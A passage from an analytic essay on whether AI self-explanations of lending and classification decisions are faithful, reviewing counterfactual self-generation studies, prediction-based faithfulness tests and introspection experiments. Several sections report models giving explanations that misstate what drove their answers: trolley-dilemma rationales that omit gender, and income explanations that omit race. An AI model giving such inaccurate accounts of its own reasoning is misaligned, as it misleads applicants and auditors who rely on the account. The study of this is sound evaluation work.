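Freiesleben and colleagues propose giving people three other kinds of evidence. The first is how often equally good models disagree about their case. Suppose a lender trains 100 such models, and 70 refuse an applicant while 30 approve. At least 30% of the models must be wrong, because 30 are wrong if refusal is correct and 70 are wrong if approval is correct. That 30% is the minimum chance of error for a model picked at random from the 100, not the chance that the applicant's refusal is wrong. Agreement doesn't prove a decision right either, since all 100 models could share the same mistake.

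Incorrect data are a more direct ground for challenging a refusal. A credit file might contain the debts of someone else with the same name. The applicant should be able to see the data and run the model with the corrected values. If the answer changes, the lender has to reverse its decision or admit that it does not trust its own model. The Court's judgment supports giving applicants access to the data and, to some extent, information about how different inputs would change the result. The Court did not say that people may query the model themselves.

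The last kind is relevant evidence that the system never considered. For instance, a student whose essay a program flags as cheating could produce drafts and a version history. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that more evidence does not increase an ideal model's errors on average. But a conventional scoring model has no input for an essay's history, so somebody has to judge how much weight to give the new evidence.

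These proposals assume that the decision maker wants accurate decisions and will correct an error once somebody proves it. They could also be expensive, and access to the model could expose trade secrets. The paper argues that the GDPR may already grant rights to all three kinds of evidence, but CK's case does not directly support a duty to train rival models.

Few lenders could train 100 language models, and running several existing models is not a true substitute, because they were not trained on the same data for the same task. New evidence is easy to add to a prompt, but the answer may change because of the new wording rather than the evidence, as Priest's audit of complaints showed. A lender reconsidering an application should therefore rerun the original several times alongside the new version, and have a person check whether the added evidence justifies a different answer.

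## Asking a model what would have changed its answer

A lender that wants to tell a rejected applicant what would have led to approval could ask the model that made the decision to rewrite the application into a version it predicts it would have approved. In 2025, Mayne and colleagues checked thousands of these self-generated counterfactuals on tasks small enough that they knew a model's answer to every possible input.

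### Three tasks with every input tested

Seven models, including Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3, classified every combination of features in three tasks. The first was the income question, with its 1,920 combinations of age and education. In the second, the models were given the floor area and the number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors for 1,600 houses, and judged whether each house's price was above $1.5 million. In the third, they were given the age, sex, systolic blood pressure and total cholesterol of 1,936 patients, and judged whether each patient had heart disease. The test compares a model's claims about its own answers with those answers, so it doesn't matter here whether the answers were correct.

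After each answer, the researchers asked the model, in the same conversation, to revise the input so that it would give the opposite answer. In one condition, they gave no further instructions. In the other, they also asked for the smallest change that would work, explained how they would measure its size, and said that the revised input should fall just on the other side of the model's decision boundary.

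They then looked up the model's answer to the revised input, which it had already given in a separate session. The separation matters because a model with its own claim in the conversation may just answer consistently with it. For the six models run at temperature 0, the stored answer is nearly as good as a new query. o3 ran at temperature 1, so its stored answer to an input near the boundary is a single random draw.

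### Validity, minimality and excess distance

A counterfactual is valid if the model's answer really changes. It is minimal if no smaller change would have been enough. To compare changes in years with changes in blood pressure, Mayne and colleagues used Gower's distance, which divides the difference in each feature by that feature's full range and averages the results. For inputs a and b with p features,

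d(a, b) = (1/p) × Σ |a_k − b_k| / range_k.

The distance is 0 for identical inputs and 1 for opposite corners of the dataset. If x is the original input, x′ the model's valid counterfactual and x* the closest input that gets the opposite answer, then

excess distance = d(x, x′) − d(x, x*).

Suppose a model classifies a 60-year-old man with a blood pressure of 150 and a cholesterol level of 240 as having heart disease, and the closest input with the opposite answer is the same man with a blood pressure of 130. Blood pressure runs from 110 to 180 in this dataset, a range of 70, and there are four features, so the distance is (20/70)/4, or about 0.071. If the model suggests 110, the counterfactual is valid, but its distance is (40/70)/4, or about 0.143, which is an excess of 0.071. If the model suggests 140, the answer is still heart disease, so the counterfactual is invalid and excess distance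 doesn't apply.

The measure does not account for whether a patient can make a given change. Five years of age count as 0.025 and ten points of blood pressure as 0.036, so becoming five years younger counts as a smaller change than a ten-point change in blood pressure.

### Too far, or not far enough

The averages for the seven models show the two kinds of failure.

| Task | Valid, asked freely | Mean excess | Valid, asked for the smallest change | Mean excess | Smallest change found |
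|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97% | 0.13 | 36% | 0.02 | 18% |
| House prices | 96% | 0.36 | 20% | 0.03 | 12% |
| Heart disease | 98% | 0.36 | 27% | 0.02 | 14% |

When the models were free to suggest any change to the input, their suggestions nearly always changed the answer but were larger than necessary. o3's suggestions worked every time on all three tasks, but exceeded the smallest sufficient change by an average of 0.16, 0.42 and 0.50. Moving a patient's blood pressure across its full range adds only 0.25, so an excess of 0.50 means o3 was changing several features at once. To push a house above $1.5 million, o3 returned the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time, with 10,000 square feet and the maximum number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. That answer is correct, but it doesn't tell the owner of a house just below the line what smaller change would have been enough.

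When asked for the smallest change that would alter their answer, the models mostly proposed changes that were too small. The best result was 67% valid counterfactuals, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 on the income task, but the same model reached only 18% on house prices. Averaged over all models and tasks, the models found the smallest valid change in 14.9% of cases, compared with 2.9% when asked for a counterfactual without that requirement. For a loan applicant, a change that is too small is worse than one that is larger than necessary, because the applicant would make the change and still be refused the loan.

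The low excess in the second condition makes the models look better than they are. Excess is measured only on valid counterfactuals, and a tiny change is valid only if the input was already next to the boundary. In the house task, the smallest possible change is 500 square feet. A program that knew nothing about the model and always added or removed 500 square feet would have an excess of zero whenever it flipped the answer, and each of those cases would count as finding the smallest change. Mayne and colleagues don't report how such a program would have scored, so it is hard to tell how much knowledge of the boundary the 14.9% represents.

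The pattern persisted when the researchers ran the models at temperature 1. For Llama 3.3 70B, it also persisted across 20 rewordings of the request and with three other measures of distance.

### Why the models missed

Mayne and colleagues tested three explanations for the invalid counterfactuals. An unstable decision boundary is unlikely to be the cause, because 91.4% of Llama's invalid counterfactuals on the income task stayed invalid under all 50 wordings of the question.

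Another possibility is that the models couldn't compute the distance. The researchers gave them a house and four alternatives and asked which was closest. The models that reason before answering were right 98% to 100% of the time, and the others 58% to 72%, where guessing would give 25%. Poor arithmetic may hold back the weaker models, but it can't explain why o3, which got all 1,000 questions right, produced valid counterfactuals for only 40% of houses. I also don't see how it could explain invalid counterfactuals in general, because a model that knew its boundary but measured badly would pick a larger change than necessary, which would still flip the answer.

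The remaining explanation is that the models failed to predict their own answers. Mayne and colleagues read 30 of the reasoning texts that DeepSeek-R1 70B wrote for the house task and found no explicit attempt to predict its own answer. The model reasoned instead about what makes houses expensive, or about the boundary of some other model that it couldn't inspect. They then told it to propose a change, predict how it would answer in a new session, adjust the change, repeat this for at least five candidates and choose the closest one that worked. The model followed these steps, but validity rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and many of its predictions appeared to be wrong.

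This is partly an argument by elimination, and the direct evidence comes from one model on one task. The researchers leave open whether the inability is fundamental. They point out that ordinary training does not reward a model for predicting what it would say in another conversation.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, supplied that reward. They edited prompts, measured how often each edit changed a model's behaviour, and trained two Qwen models to predict these effects on their own behaviour. Both improved substantially, to about the level of Claude Opus 4.8, which predicted the effects from reading the conversation alone. They also trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on each other's results, and each learned to predict the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. So a model can learn how it tends to behave, but on this evidence it predicts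 its own decision boundary no better than another model trained on the same data.

Models do much better when they are given the rules. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) asked 20 models to explain refusals produced by a fixed set of rules, which were in the prompt. One family had too many assets for public housing and also owned a suitable home, either of which was enough for a refusal. Gemma 4 12B cited only the assets. That reason is true, but if the family brought its assets under the limit, it would be refused again because of the home. The five strongest models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, avoided this mistake in 92% to 99% of refusals with several reasons. The models are newer than those Mayne and colleagues tested, and the test is more lenient, since an explanation passes if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the refusal, even if it doesn't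 say which change. Still, the gap fits the idea that the main difficulty is knowing a boundary that nobody has written down.

### The same request on free text

Ordinary text, such as a complaint letter, has no fixed list of possible values. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues tried the method on such text in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (September 2026), using ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, and judged whether a statement follows from a short paragraph. Each model then tried to reverse its own label by changing the text as little as possible, and classified the result.

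Model size made the largest difference. The smallest model in each family reversed its label in 4% to 51% of cases, depending on the task, and the largest in 87% to 94%. Kalyvas and colleagues estimate that each doubling in size adds about 12 percentage points, but most of the gain comes among the smaller models. On film reviews, Llama with 70 billion parameters did no better than Llama with 8 billion, and Qwen with 72 billion did no better than Qwen with 32 billion on either task. This agrees with the earlier study, which found no clear link between general ability and success. All of its models of known size had at least 27 billion parameters. Some of the smallest models' failures may not reflect poor self-knowledge, because a model that calls nearly every review positive is unlikely to change its label after any rewrite.

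The researchers also compared three ways of asking. The plain prompt stated the label and asked for a rewrite. The second kept the original classification in the same conversation, and the third had the model list the words behind its label and then change only those. Keeping the conversation gave the highest flip rate in 12 of 20 combinations of model and task, but the differences were small. Averaged over all 20, the flip rates were 62% for the plain prompt, 65% with the conversation and 63% with the list of words.

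Both datasets include passages that people had marked as evidence for the correct label, so Kalyvas and colleagues could measure what share of a model's edits fell inside them. That share was 44% to 61% for the largest models and 23% to 40% for the smallest. A model may depend on words that people ignore, so an edit outside the marked passages is not necessarily a mistake. It is also hard to judge how good 61% is without knowing what share of random edits would have fallen inside the passages.

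Listing the words first gave the best match with the human evidence and the closest rewrites, each in 15 of the 20 combinations, but it didn't consistently make the label flip more often. A customer would probably find these explanations the most convincing of the three, although they were no more reliable.

Models were asked for minimal changes in both settings, yet flip rates were near 90% on free text while validity was low on the three tables, probably because what counts as small differs. Changing "dull" to "engaging" alters one word and moves a review most of the way across the scale, while the smallest step in the house data is 500 square feet. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the original text remained, and they state that they did not look for the smallest possible change. Nobody could test every possible review to find it. The models may therefore have overshot on free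 text as they did on the tables, despite the high validity.

### Letting a program find the change

An operator can use a program to find counterfactuals instead of asking the model for them. The program alters the input, submits each version in a new session, and reports only the changes that flipped the answer.

For the patient with a blood pressure of 150, the program would try the closest alternatives first. Only 22 inputs in the dataset are closer to his than the version with 130, and one other (170) is equally close, so the program would need at most 24 queries to find the smallest valid change. The models themselves found it in about one case in seven.

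But a loan file with twenty fields and ten possible values in each has 10^20 versions, so the program has to choose which ones to try. It also has to try changing several facts at once. In the public housing case, changing one fact at a time would never get the applicant in.

*Agentic Search for Counterfactual Recourse under Fixed LLM Budgets* (Tabei, 2026) uses a language model to propose the changes and the decision model to check each one. On four sets of financial and census records, this method found an average of 75 distinct valid changes per case, using 30 calls to the language model, about 127 checks and 232 seconds. DiCE, an older method that tries changes at random, used 10,000 checks but took only about one second. It found 21 distinct valid changes, which altered fewer fields.

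DiCE was so fast because the decision models were conventional classifiers, which answer almost instantly. If the decision model were a language model that took one second per query, 10,000 checks in a row would take nearly three hours, and the approach with 127 checks would be faster. In *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed a search for this situation, in which a language model decides from labelled examples in its prompt. The search saves queries by focusing on the few fields that matter most. They also warn that different examples can change both the decision and the change that would reverse it, so a lender that updates its prompt has to search again.

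For free text, the program needs a way to write the alternatives. In *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026), a language model rewrites the text and a classifier checks whether the label has changed. If it hasn't, the language model gets feedback, such as the classifier's confidence or a written critique, and tries again. The program stops at the first flip because further polishing sometimes undid it. The results below used Llama 3.3 70B as the writer and written critiques as feedback.

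| Text | Label flips, one attempt | Label flips, repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 92% | 99.6% |
| News topics | 42% | 90% |
| Whether a statement follows from a text (editing the text) | 40% | 57% |

In the last row, the program found no valid change for more than two texts in five, even with repeated attempts, though a failed search doesn't prove that none exists. On news, the extra flips came with heavier rewriting, and the similarity between the original and the new text fell from 0.71 to 0.53. The classifier was BERT, a small older model, and not the language model itself, so these rates may not hold when a large model makes the decision.

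Methods that use the classifier's internals flip its labels more often. *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (McAleese and Keane, 2024) reports that a search using the classifier's gradients, which indicate how each word pushes the score, flipped 96% to 99% of labels. GPT-4 Turbo, working from a prompt alone, flipped 26% to 42% on the harder of the two tasks. Its sentences read more naturally, though, and a bank that rents its model can't use the gradient-based search because it has no access to the gradients.

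If the model gives an open-ended reply instead of a label, the program also needs a rule for deciding when the reply has changed enough. *CELL your Model* (Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar, 2024) uses a scoring function for this and caps the number of queries for long texts.

Karvonen and colleagues paid about $1 to $2 for each investigation, in which an AI agent tested 5 to 15 edits to a prompt and sampled the model repeatedly after each one. In one, Gemma 3 27B had misdescribed a short function for generating random numbers. Renaming the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" cut the error from 26 of 30 responses to 1. A price of $1 to $2 is affordable for a contested loan or a disputed grant, but perhaps not for every complaint about a $5 fee. The agent was looking for a cause, and finding the smallest change that alters the answer would take more tests.

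### Which change to report

The smallest valid change is often a poor one to give an applicant because it tends to lie just past the boundary, where a rewording or a rerun could easily reverse the approval. A lender would do better to look for the smallest change that leads to approval by a clear margin, such as a probability of at least 0.8 when the threshold is 0.5. For models that reason before answering, the lender could require approval in nearly all of, say, twenty runs.

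A search for the smallest change that flips a decision can also return a meaningless one. Tabei notes that such searches resemble attacks on a classifier, which exploit its quirks to get a different answer. If deleting a polite phrase from a complaint turns a refusal into a refund, the counterfactual is valid and very small. An auditor should want to know about it, but a customer can't do much with it, and a bank that sent it out as an explanation would be admitting that its decision was arbitrary. Somebody who knows the policy therefore has to list the facts the program may change.

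Applicants will also infer more from a verified change than the test established. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives the example of a lender refusing a loan to a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in the bank. If the lender names a higher income and balance that would have led to approval, the applicant will assume that earning even more would be fine too. The paper shows that this assumption can be false when the decision boundary is complex. The program can also test a few higher incomes, and the lender can then give the applicant a range in which every tested value led to approval.

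## Using a model's explanation to predict its other decisions

If a model explains that it refused an applicant because her income was too low, she will expect a higher income to help, and a neighbour with the same income will expect to be refused too. Both predictions are about decisions the model has not made yet, and anyone with access to the model can check them. These checks are a less demanding test of the explanation than asking the model for the exact change that would reverse its decision, which models mostly failed to give.

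*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses a test of this kind to make the strongest case so far for self-explanations. It is based on the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict how the model will decide related cases. Harry Mayne also led the 2025 study that found those failures, so the two results need reconciling.

### How the test works

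A model first decides a case and explains its decision. A second model, the predictor, receives the case, the decision and a slightly altered case, and predicts how the first model will decide the altered one. The predictor then receives the explanation as well and predicts again. Finally, the first model decides the altered case, which shows whether each prediction was right.

The measure is the gain in accuracy divided by the room for gain:

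gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If the predictor is right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20 = 0.30, so the explanations removed 30% of the errors. A gain of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no help, and a negative gain means the explanations made the predictor worse. A rise from 50% to 65% is also a gain of 0.30, although it adds 15 correct predictions per hundred instead of 6, so it is best to report both accuracies as well.

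Accuracy without explanations matters because many altered cases are easy to predict. If a bank refunds a customer who was charged twice, most people will guess that it would also refund her if she were a year older. If a test measured accuracy only with the explanation, that guess would count as evidence that the explanation helped.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on 7,000 pairs of cases, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Six datasets were tables of data about people, which the researchers turned into short descriptions. From these, the models predicted heart disease, diabetes, income, whether breast cancer would return, whether an employee would leave, and whether a bank's customer would open a deposit. The seventh dataset contained computer-generated dilemmas about self-driving cars.

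In the six tables, the altered case was another real row that differed in at most two features. Using real rows avoids the impossible people that arbitrary changes can produce, such as an executive on an entry-level salary or a woman in her thirties who went through menopause after 40. A model may treat such cases strangely. The results below are averages over five language models that acted as predictors.

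### Explanations helped for all 18 models

The gain ranged from 11% for the smallest Qwen model to 37% for Gemma 3 4B. For GPT-5.2, explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 72.5% to 82.1%, a gain of 35%. Larger Qwen models had higher gains than smaller ones, but the commercial models showed no such trend. Claude Opus 4.5 had a gain of 28%, compared with 33% for the much smaller GPT-5 nano. Letting a model reason for longer made little difference to the gain.

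A high gain doesn't mean that the decisions were good. Gemma 3 4B's explanations were the most useful for predicting its decisions, but on the six datasets with known answers it was right only 53% of the time, little better than a coin toss. *Self-CTRL* (2026), which proposes using this kind of test to train models, gives the example of a model that refuses a request if and only if it contains the word "bomb". That would be a silly policy, but an accurate description of it would be a useful explanation.

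Part of the gain came from the predictors making fewer false predictions of change. When the first model's answer stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of cases without the explanation and in 12% to 20% with it. They seem to have treated a feature as important because it had been altered. A predictor that always repeated the original answer would never make this mistake, and its score would be a useful extra baseline.

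Models that predicted better without explanations also gained less from them. With explanations, Qwen3-32B's accuracy rose from 65.0% to 76.9%, eliminating 34% of its errors, while Gemini 3 Flash's rose from 79.4% to 84.2%, eliminating 23%. The strongest models of late 2026 might gain even less.

This is consistent with the finding that models cannot locate their own boundaries, because an explanation can help someone predict a model's other decisions just by identifying the features that matter and the direction of their effect. For example, "She has only just joined the company" helps predict the answer for someone who joined four years ago, even if the model cannot identify the length of service at which its answer would change.

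### Does a model explain itself better than another model would?

A predictor might benefit from any sensible explanation, even one written by a different model. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model that had given the same answer but belonged to another family. They used the top three models from each family.

| Family | Gain with the model's own explanation | Gain with another family's explanation | Difference (percentage points) |
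|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

The model's own explanation won in every family, even against stronger models, and chance is an unlikely reason for any of the differences.

One case shows where the advantage can come from. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized that she had been there for less than two years, while Sonnet's emphasized her low pay and junior post given her age and degree. In the altered case, she had a postgraduate degree and had been there for three to five years. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, while Sonnet still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors got both models' new answers right when given each model's own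 explanation, and both wrong when given the other model's.

The advantage is real but small. An outsider's explanation gave about nine-tenths of the benefit, and the remaining tenth amounts to roughly one more correct prediction in a hundred. Mayne and colleagues interpret the advantage as privileged self-knowledge. Some of it may come from the reasoning that a model writes before answering, which other models don't see, but the Gemma models do not reason first and still had a small advantage. A model's explanation may also reveal its general opinions, such as that new employees tend to leave, which the model then applies to the next case. That would help a predictor even if the model had observed nothing about how it reached this particular decision.

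### Explanations that misled every predictor

In about 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading. The rate was 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. The term is a little harsh, because the count includes cases that the predictors would have got wrong without the explanation.

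In their main example, a self-driving car's brakes have failed. If it continues, it will hit a barrier and kill the four men inside. If it swerves, it will kill four women of the same professions who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that when the number of deaths is equal, keeping to the current path is generally better than swerving into people. Anyone who believed this explanation would expect the same choice with the genders swapped. But when the women were in the car and the men were on the crossing, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve.

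Claude Opus 4.5 did the same after citing a principle against actively causing harm. Both models spared the women in both versions, and neither explanation mentioned gender. Each model answered each version only once, so run-to-run variation could have contributed, though that is less plausible when two models reverse in the same direction. Running each version twenty times would settle whether it did.

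Another example is closer to lending. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married woman in a managerial job earned more than $50,000 in 1994, and named her occupation as the dominant factor. It predicted that a Black, divorced woman with the same job, education and hours did not. Its explanation of the first prediction mentioned neither race nor marital status. A lender would need to know which of them changed the prediction, but this pair doesn't show that because both differed.

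In the income task, highly misleading explanations were on average no more common when race, sex or age changed than when those attributes stayed the same, but they were more common when education changed. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly struggle to describe how they use relevant features, and are not hiding social bias. The evidence that they are not hiding bias is weak. If race seldom changes a model's answer, an explanation that omits race will seldom mislead a predictor, whether or not the model's explanations would mention race when it did affect the answer.

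The researchers also checked how much of the failure was due to inconsistent decisions, since nobody can reliably predict a model that answers the same question differently each time. They ran Qwen3-32B and Gemma 3 27B repeatedly and calculated the score of an ideal predictor that always knew each model's most common answer. Its gain would have been 78% for Qwen and 91% for Gemma, while the measured gains were 36% and 35%. Most of what was missing from the explanations was therefore regular behaviour that a better explanation could have described.

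### What happened when people made the predictions

Explanations may help people, such as applicants and caseworkers, less than they help a language model. In January 2026, Hong and Roth, in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 student volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no general-knowledge questions. The volunteers saw a question and GPT-4's answer, then guessed its answer to a follow-up question. In a second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer.

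Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a gain of about 5% by the formula above. With 100 predictions for each of seven kinds of follow-up, that is 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. The volunteers' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale of 1 to 5. The phase with explanations always came second, so practice may have contributed to both increases. Still, a caseworker who becomes much more confident but hardly more accurate is arguably worse off.

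The volunteers' notes suggest that explanations helped when they stated a criterion that the follow-up question tested. For example, GPT-4 had explained that American schools give free lunches to eligible students, and a volunteer correctly inferred that few students are guaranteed one. Explanations were less useful when the follow-up question changed a condition they did not address. One volunteer was unsure whether GPT-4 would still think that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800, noting that its answer depended on all conditions aligning and that the follow-up had changed one. Similarly, a refusal letter that mentions only low income doesn't tell an applicant whether paying off a debt would help.

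A persuasive detail could also turn a correct guess into a wrong one. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer wrongly concluded from it that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

Language models seemed to gain much more than people on the same kind of question. With GPT-4's step-by-step explanations and follow-up questions written by GPT-4, GPT-4.1's accuracy as a predictor rose from 66.0% to 80.9%. But GPT-4.1 could decline to guess, which Hong and Roth counted as an error, while the volunteers had to choose. Explanations raised the share of questions on which GPT-4.1 guessed from 77% to 92%, but its accuracy when it did guess rose only from 86.0% to 88.1%. If it had tossed a coin instead of declining, its accuracy would have risen from about 78% to 85%, about half the reported improvement.

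Both studies found that explanations help a little on average, that the choice of altered cases strongly affects the result, and that better predictors have less to gain. They differ in the size of the benefit. The human study used an older model and free-text questions, so its small gain may not be due to the human readers alone. Mayne and colleagues also tested language models as predictors on written questions about social stereotypes, and the gains were only 9.4% for Qwen3-32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B. These are close to the 5% in the human study and far below the 35% that both models reached on the main tabular datasets. Complaint letters resemble the written questions more than the tables, so a bank should not expect a 35% gain. Nobody has yet tested people on the tables, which would separate the effect of the reader from that of the task.

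### Reporting hidden weights

In both studies, a model might explain its decisions well just by describing how a sensible person would decide. To rule this out, an experiment has to give the model preferences that no sensible person would guess. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) did this with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in *Self-Interpretability*.

They invented 100 decision makers, each of whom faced one kind of choice. Macbeth, for instance, always chose between two flats. The options differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and each attribute had a random weight between −100 and 100. The decision maker always took the option with the higher weighted sum. Suppose Macbeth's weight is 50 for floor area and −30 for ceiling height, and each attribute runs from 0 to 1. A flat with values of 0.8 and 0.2 scores 50 × 0.8 − 30 × 0.2 = 34. One with 0.3 and 0.9 scores −12,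 so Macbeth takes the first.

The researchers trained both models on 50 choices by each decision maker, 5,000 in all. The training data never stated the weights that the decision makers gave to each attribute. The researchers then had the models make 50 new choices for each decision maker and used these to estimate the weights the models were using, which closely matched the intended weights. They used separate conversations to ask the models how heavily they weighed each attribute, so the models could not infer the answer from their earlier choices.

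The table gives the correlation between the reported weights and the weights in use, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

| Whose report, and about which weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, about the trained model's weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Model trained on choices, about its new weights | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
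| Original preferences, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Original preferences, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The near-zero correlations in the first row rule out common sense as the source of the reports. If the trained models had merely described what people usually want in a flat, the untrained models could have done the same and matched the weights about as well. The correlations also rule out the possibility that the models' original training data already contained the right weights.

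A correlation of 0.54 is still modest, since the reports account for only about 29% of the variation in the weights (0.54 squared is 0.29). For the third row, the researchers trained the models on correct reports for 50 of the decision makers and tested them on the other 50, then swapped the halves. The correlation there is 0.75, so the reports account for about 56% of the variation. The best result Plunkett and colleagues know of for people describing their own weights is a correlation of about 0.80.

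The last two rows matter most for an operator, because a refund model doesn't have random weights implanted in it. In these rows, the models chose for 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean buying cereal, using the preferences they already had. Training on reports improved their accuracy again. But common sense could explain this result, since a model's ordinary idea of a good cereal probably guides both its choices and its reports. The training may have taught the models to express that idea in numbers more consistently.

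Even the first result doesn't show that a model observes itself deciding. Training the model to choose like Macbeth may also have stored a fact, such as "Macbeth dislikes high ceilings", which it later recalls. Plunkett and colleagues don't rule this out, and *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) raises the same objection. An auditor might not mind where an accurate report comes from, but a recalled fact could go out of date if later training changed the model's decisions without updating the fact.

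A model can make good decisions and still report inaccurately how it made them. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, October 2026) repeated the experiment with open Qwen3 models. Partway through training, the 32-billion-parameter model's choices already correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with the weights it was using. Later in training, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained it to report anything. The smaller models learned to choose just as well but never learned to report accurately, and the reports of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models ended up negatively correlated with their choices. An operator therefore can't infer from good decisions that the explanations are good, and has to test the explanations again after every update.

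Training for better explanations may not carry over to new tasks. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) trained models on a version of the prediction test. Karvonen and colleagues report that this method improved results by 35 percentage points on questions with a planted hint, such as a suggested answer, but by only 2 points on ordinary benchmark questions. They had some success training models to predict the effects of specific edits, but weaker and mixed results training them to write open-ended explanations.

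### The case against existing faithfulness tests

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, July 2026) argues that existing tests of faithfulness do not suit self-explanations. Many of these tests delete or replace the words an explanation cites and check whether the decision changes. They were designed for older classifiers, and the paper objects to three assumptions behind them.

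The tests assume that the same reasoning leads to the same prediction, but a language model can answer an identical input differently on two runs. They also assume that similar reasoning about similar inputs leads to similar decisions, but a missing comma can change a model's answer. Finally, they assume that each part of the input contributes independently, but a model can use general knowledge to fill the gaps left by deleted words. Some models still predict a review's sentiment after every emotional word is removed. Deletion can also make a text so unnatural that the model refuses to answer.

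Testing explanations by prediction answers some of these objections. Repeated runs show how much of the failure comes from inconsistent decisions, as the ideal predictor did for Qwen and Gemma. The altered cases are natural descriptions of real people, with nothing deleted, and they can differ in two features at once, so the test doesn't treat features as independent. Sensitivity to wording remains a problem, but Mayne and colleagues found little of it where they tested for it. The gain on three datasets stayed between 26% and 30% whether they described Qwen3-32B as an assistant, a professional or a specialist.

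Prediction tests can separate faithfulness from plausibility, because a plausible but false explanation tends to produce wrong predictions, as in the traffic dilemma. Herrewijnen and colleagues set these tests aside too quickly in a footnote, on the grounds that they are rooted in both qualities.

An explanation can predict well and still name the wrong cause. Suppose that a lender's model refuses people from certain postcodes and explains each refusal by low income. If incomes in those postcodes are mostly low, someone who predicts decisions from the explanation will usually be right. The predictions will be wrong only for well-paid applicants from refused postcodes and badly paid applicants from elsewhere, who may be rare in the lender's records. Drawing altered cases from real data keeps them realistic but makes it harder to separate the effects of two features that usually occur together.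 An auditor who suspects that the model uses postcode should write those unusual applications by hand. The prediction test can also compare kinds of explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets it up for feature attributions put into words and reasons that the model wrote itself.

Herrewijnen and colleagues would rather judge self-explanations by whether they help people make better decisions, which they call actionability. For example, a model could present the evidence for and against a diagnosis and leave the decision to a doctor, who can weigh the arguments without knowing how the model produced them. This is sensible advice for a bank whose staff decide each complaint, but it does little for a customer whom a model has already refused, because she needs to know why. The researchers accept that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so for automated decisions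 their proposal still depends on some test of faithfulness.

### Why an average gain does not certify one explanation

Over 100 cases, the rise from 80% to 86% could mean that the explanations corrected six predictions and spoiled none, or that they corrected sixteen and spoiled ten. The gain is 0.30 either way, but in the second situation one explanation in ten made a correct prediction wrong, and we can't tell which ones from the average.

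An average over several tasks can also hide a task on which explanations make predictions worse. Gemma 3 12B had a gain of 34% overall but −30% on the traffic dilemmas, where all the other Gemma models and the two smallest Qwen models also had negative gains. The average gain across all 18 models ranged from 6% on the dilemmas to 43% on diabetes. A bank would therefore learn little from a published average about whether its model's explanations help predict refund decisions.

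A model's stated confidence is only a rough guide to how much its explanation helps predict its other decisions. Across all models, explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 11.9 percentage points when the model rated its confidence high, 10.2 when medium and 4.5 when low. For Claude Opus 4.5, the gap between high and medium was larger, at 16.8 points against 8.9. The ratings did not identify correct decisions, as models were right in 57% of the cases they rated high and 68% of those they rated low.

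To check an explanation, an operator has to test what it predicts about other cases. Suppose the bank's model refuses a refund because the customer "reported the charge too late". Before running any tests, someone at the bank writes down what this explanation implies. An earlier report should lead to a refund, while a different branch or a politer tone should change nothing. The bank then runs each altered complaint through the model several times. An alteration is useful only if someone who has read the explanation would predict a different decision from someone who hasn't, because a case that anyone could predict without the explanation doesn't test it.

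Even if the explanation correctly predicted all ten decisions, and the ten alterations were a random sample of the relevant ones, it could still fail on up to about 26% of the rest, at 95% confidence. Some explanations can't be tested this way. If the model attributes a refusal to "a combination of factors", no altered complaint could prove that explanation wrong, so the bank should treat it as no explanation.

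## Comparing a mortgage decision with the model's internal activity

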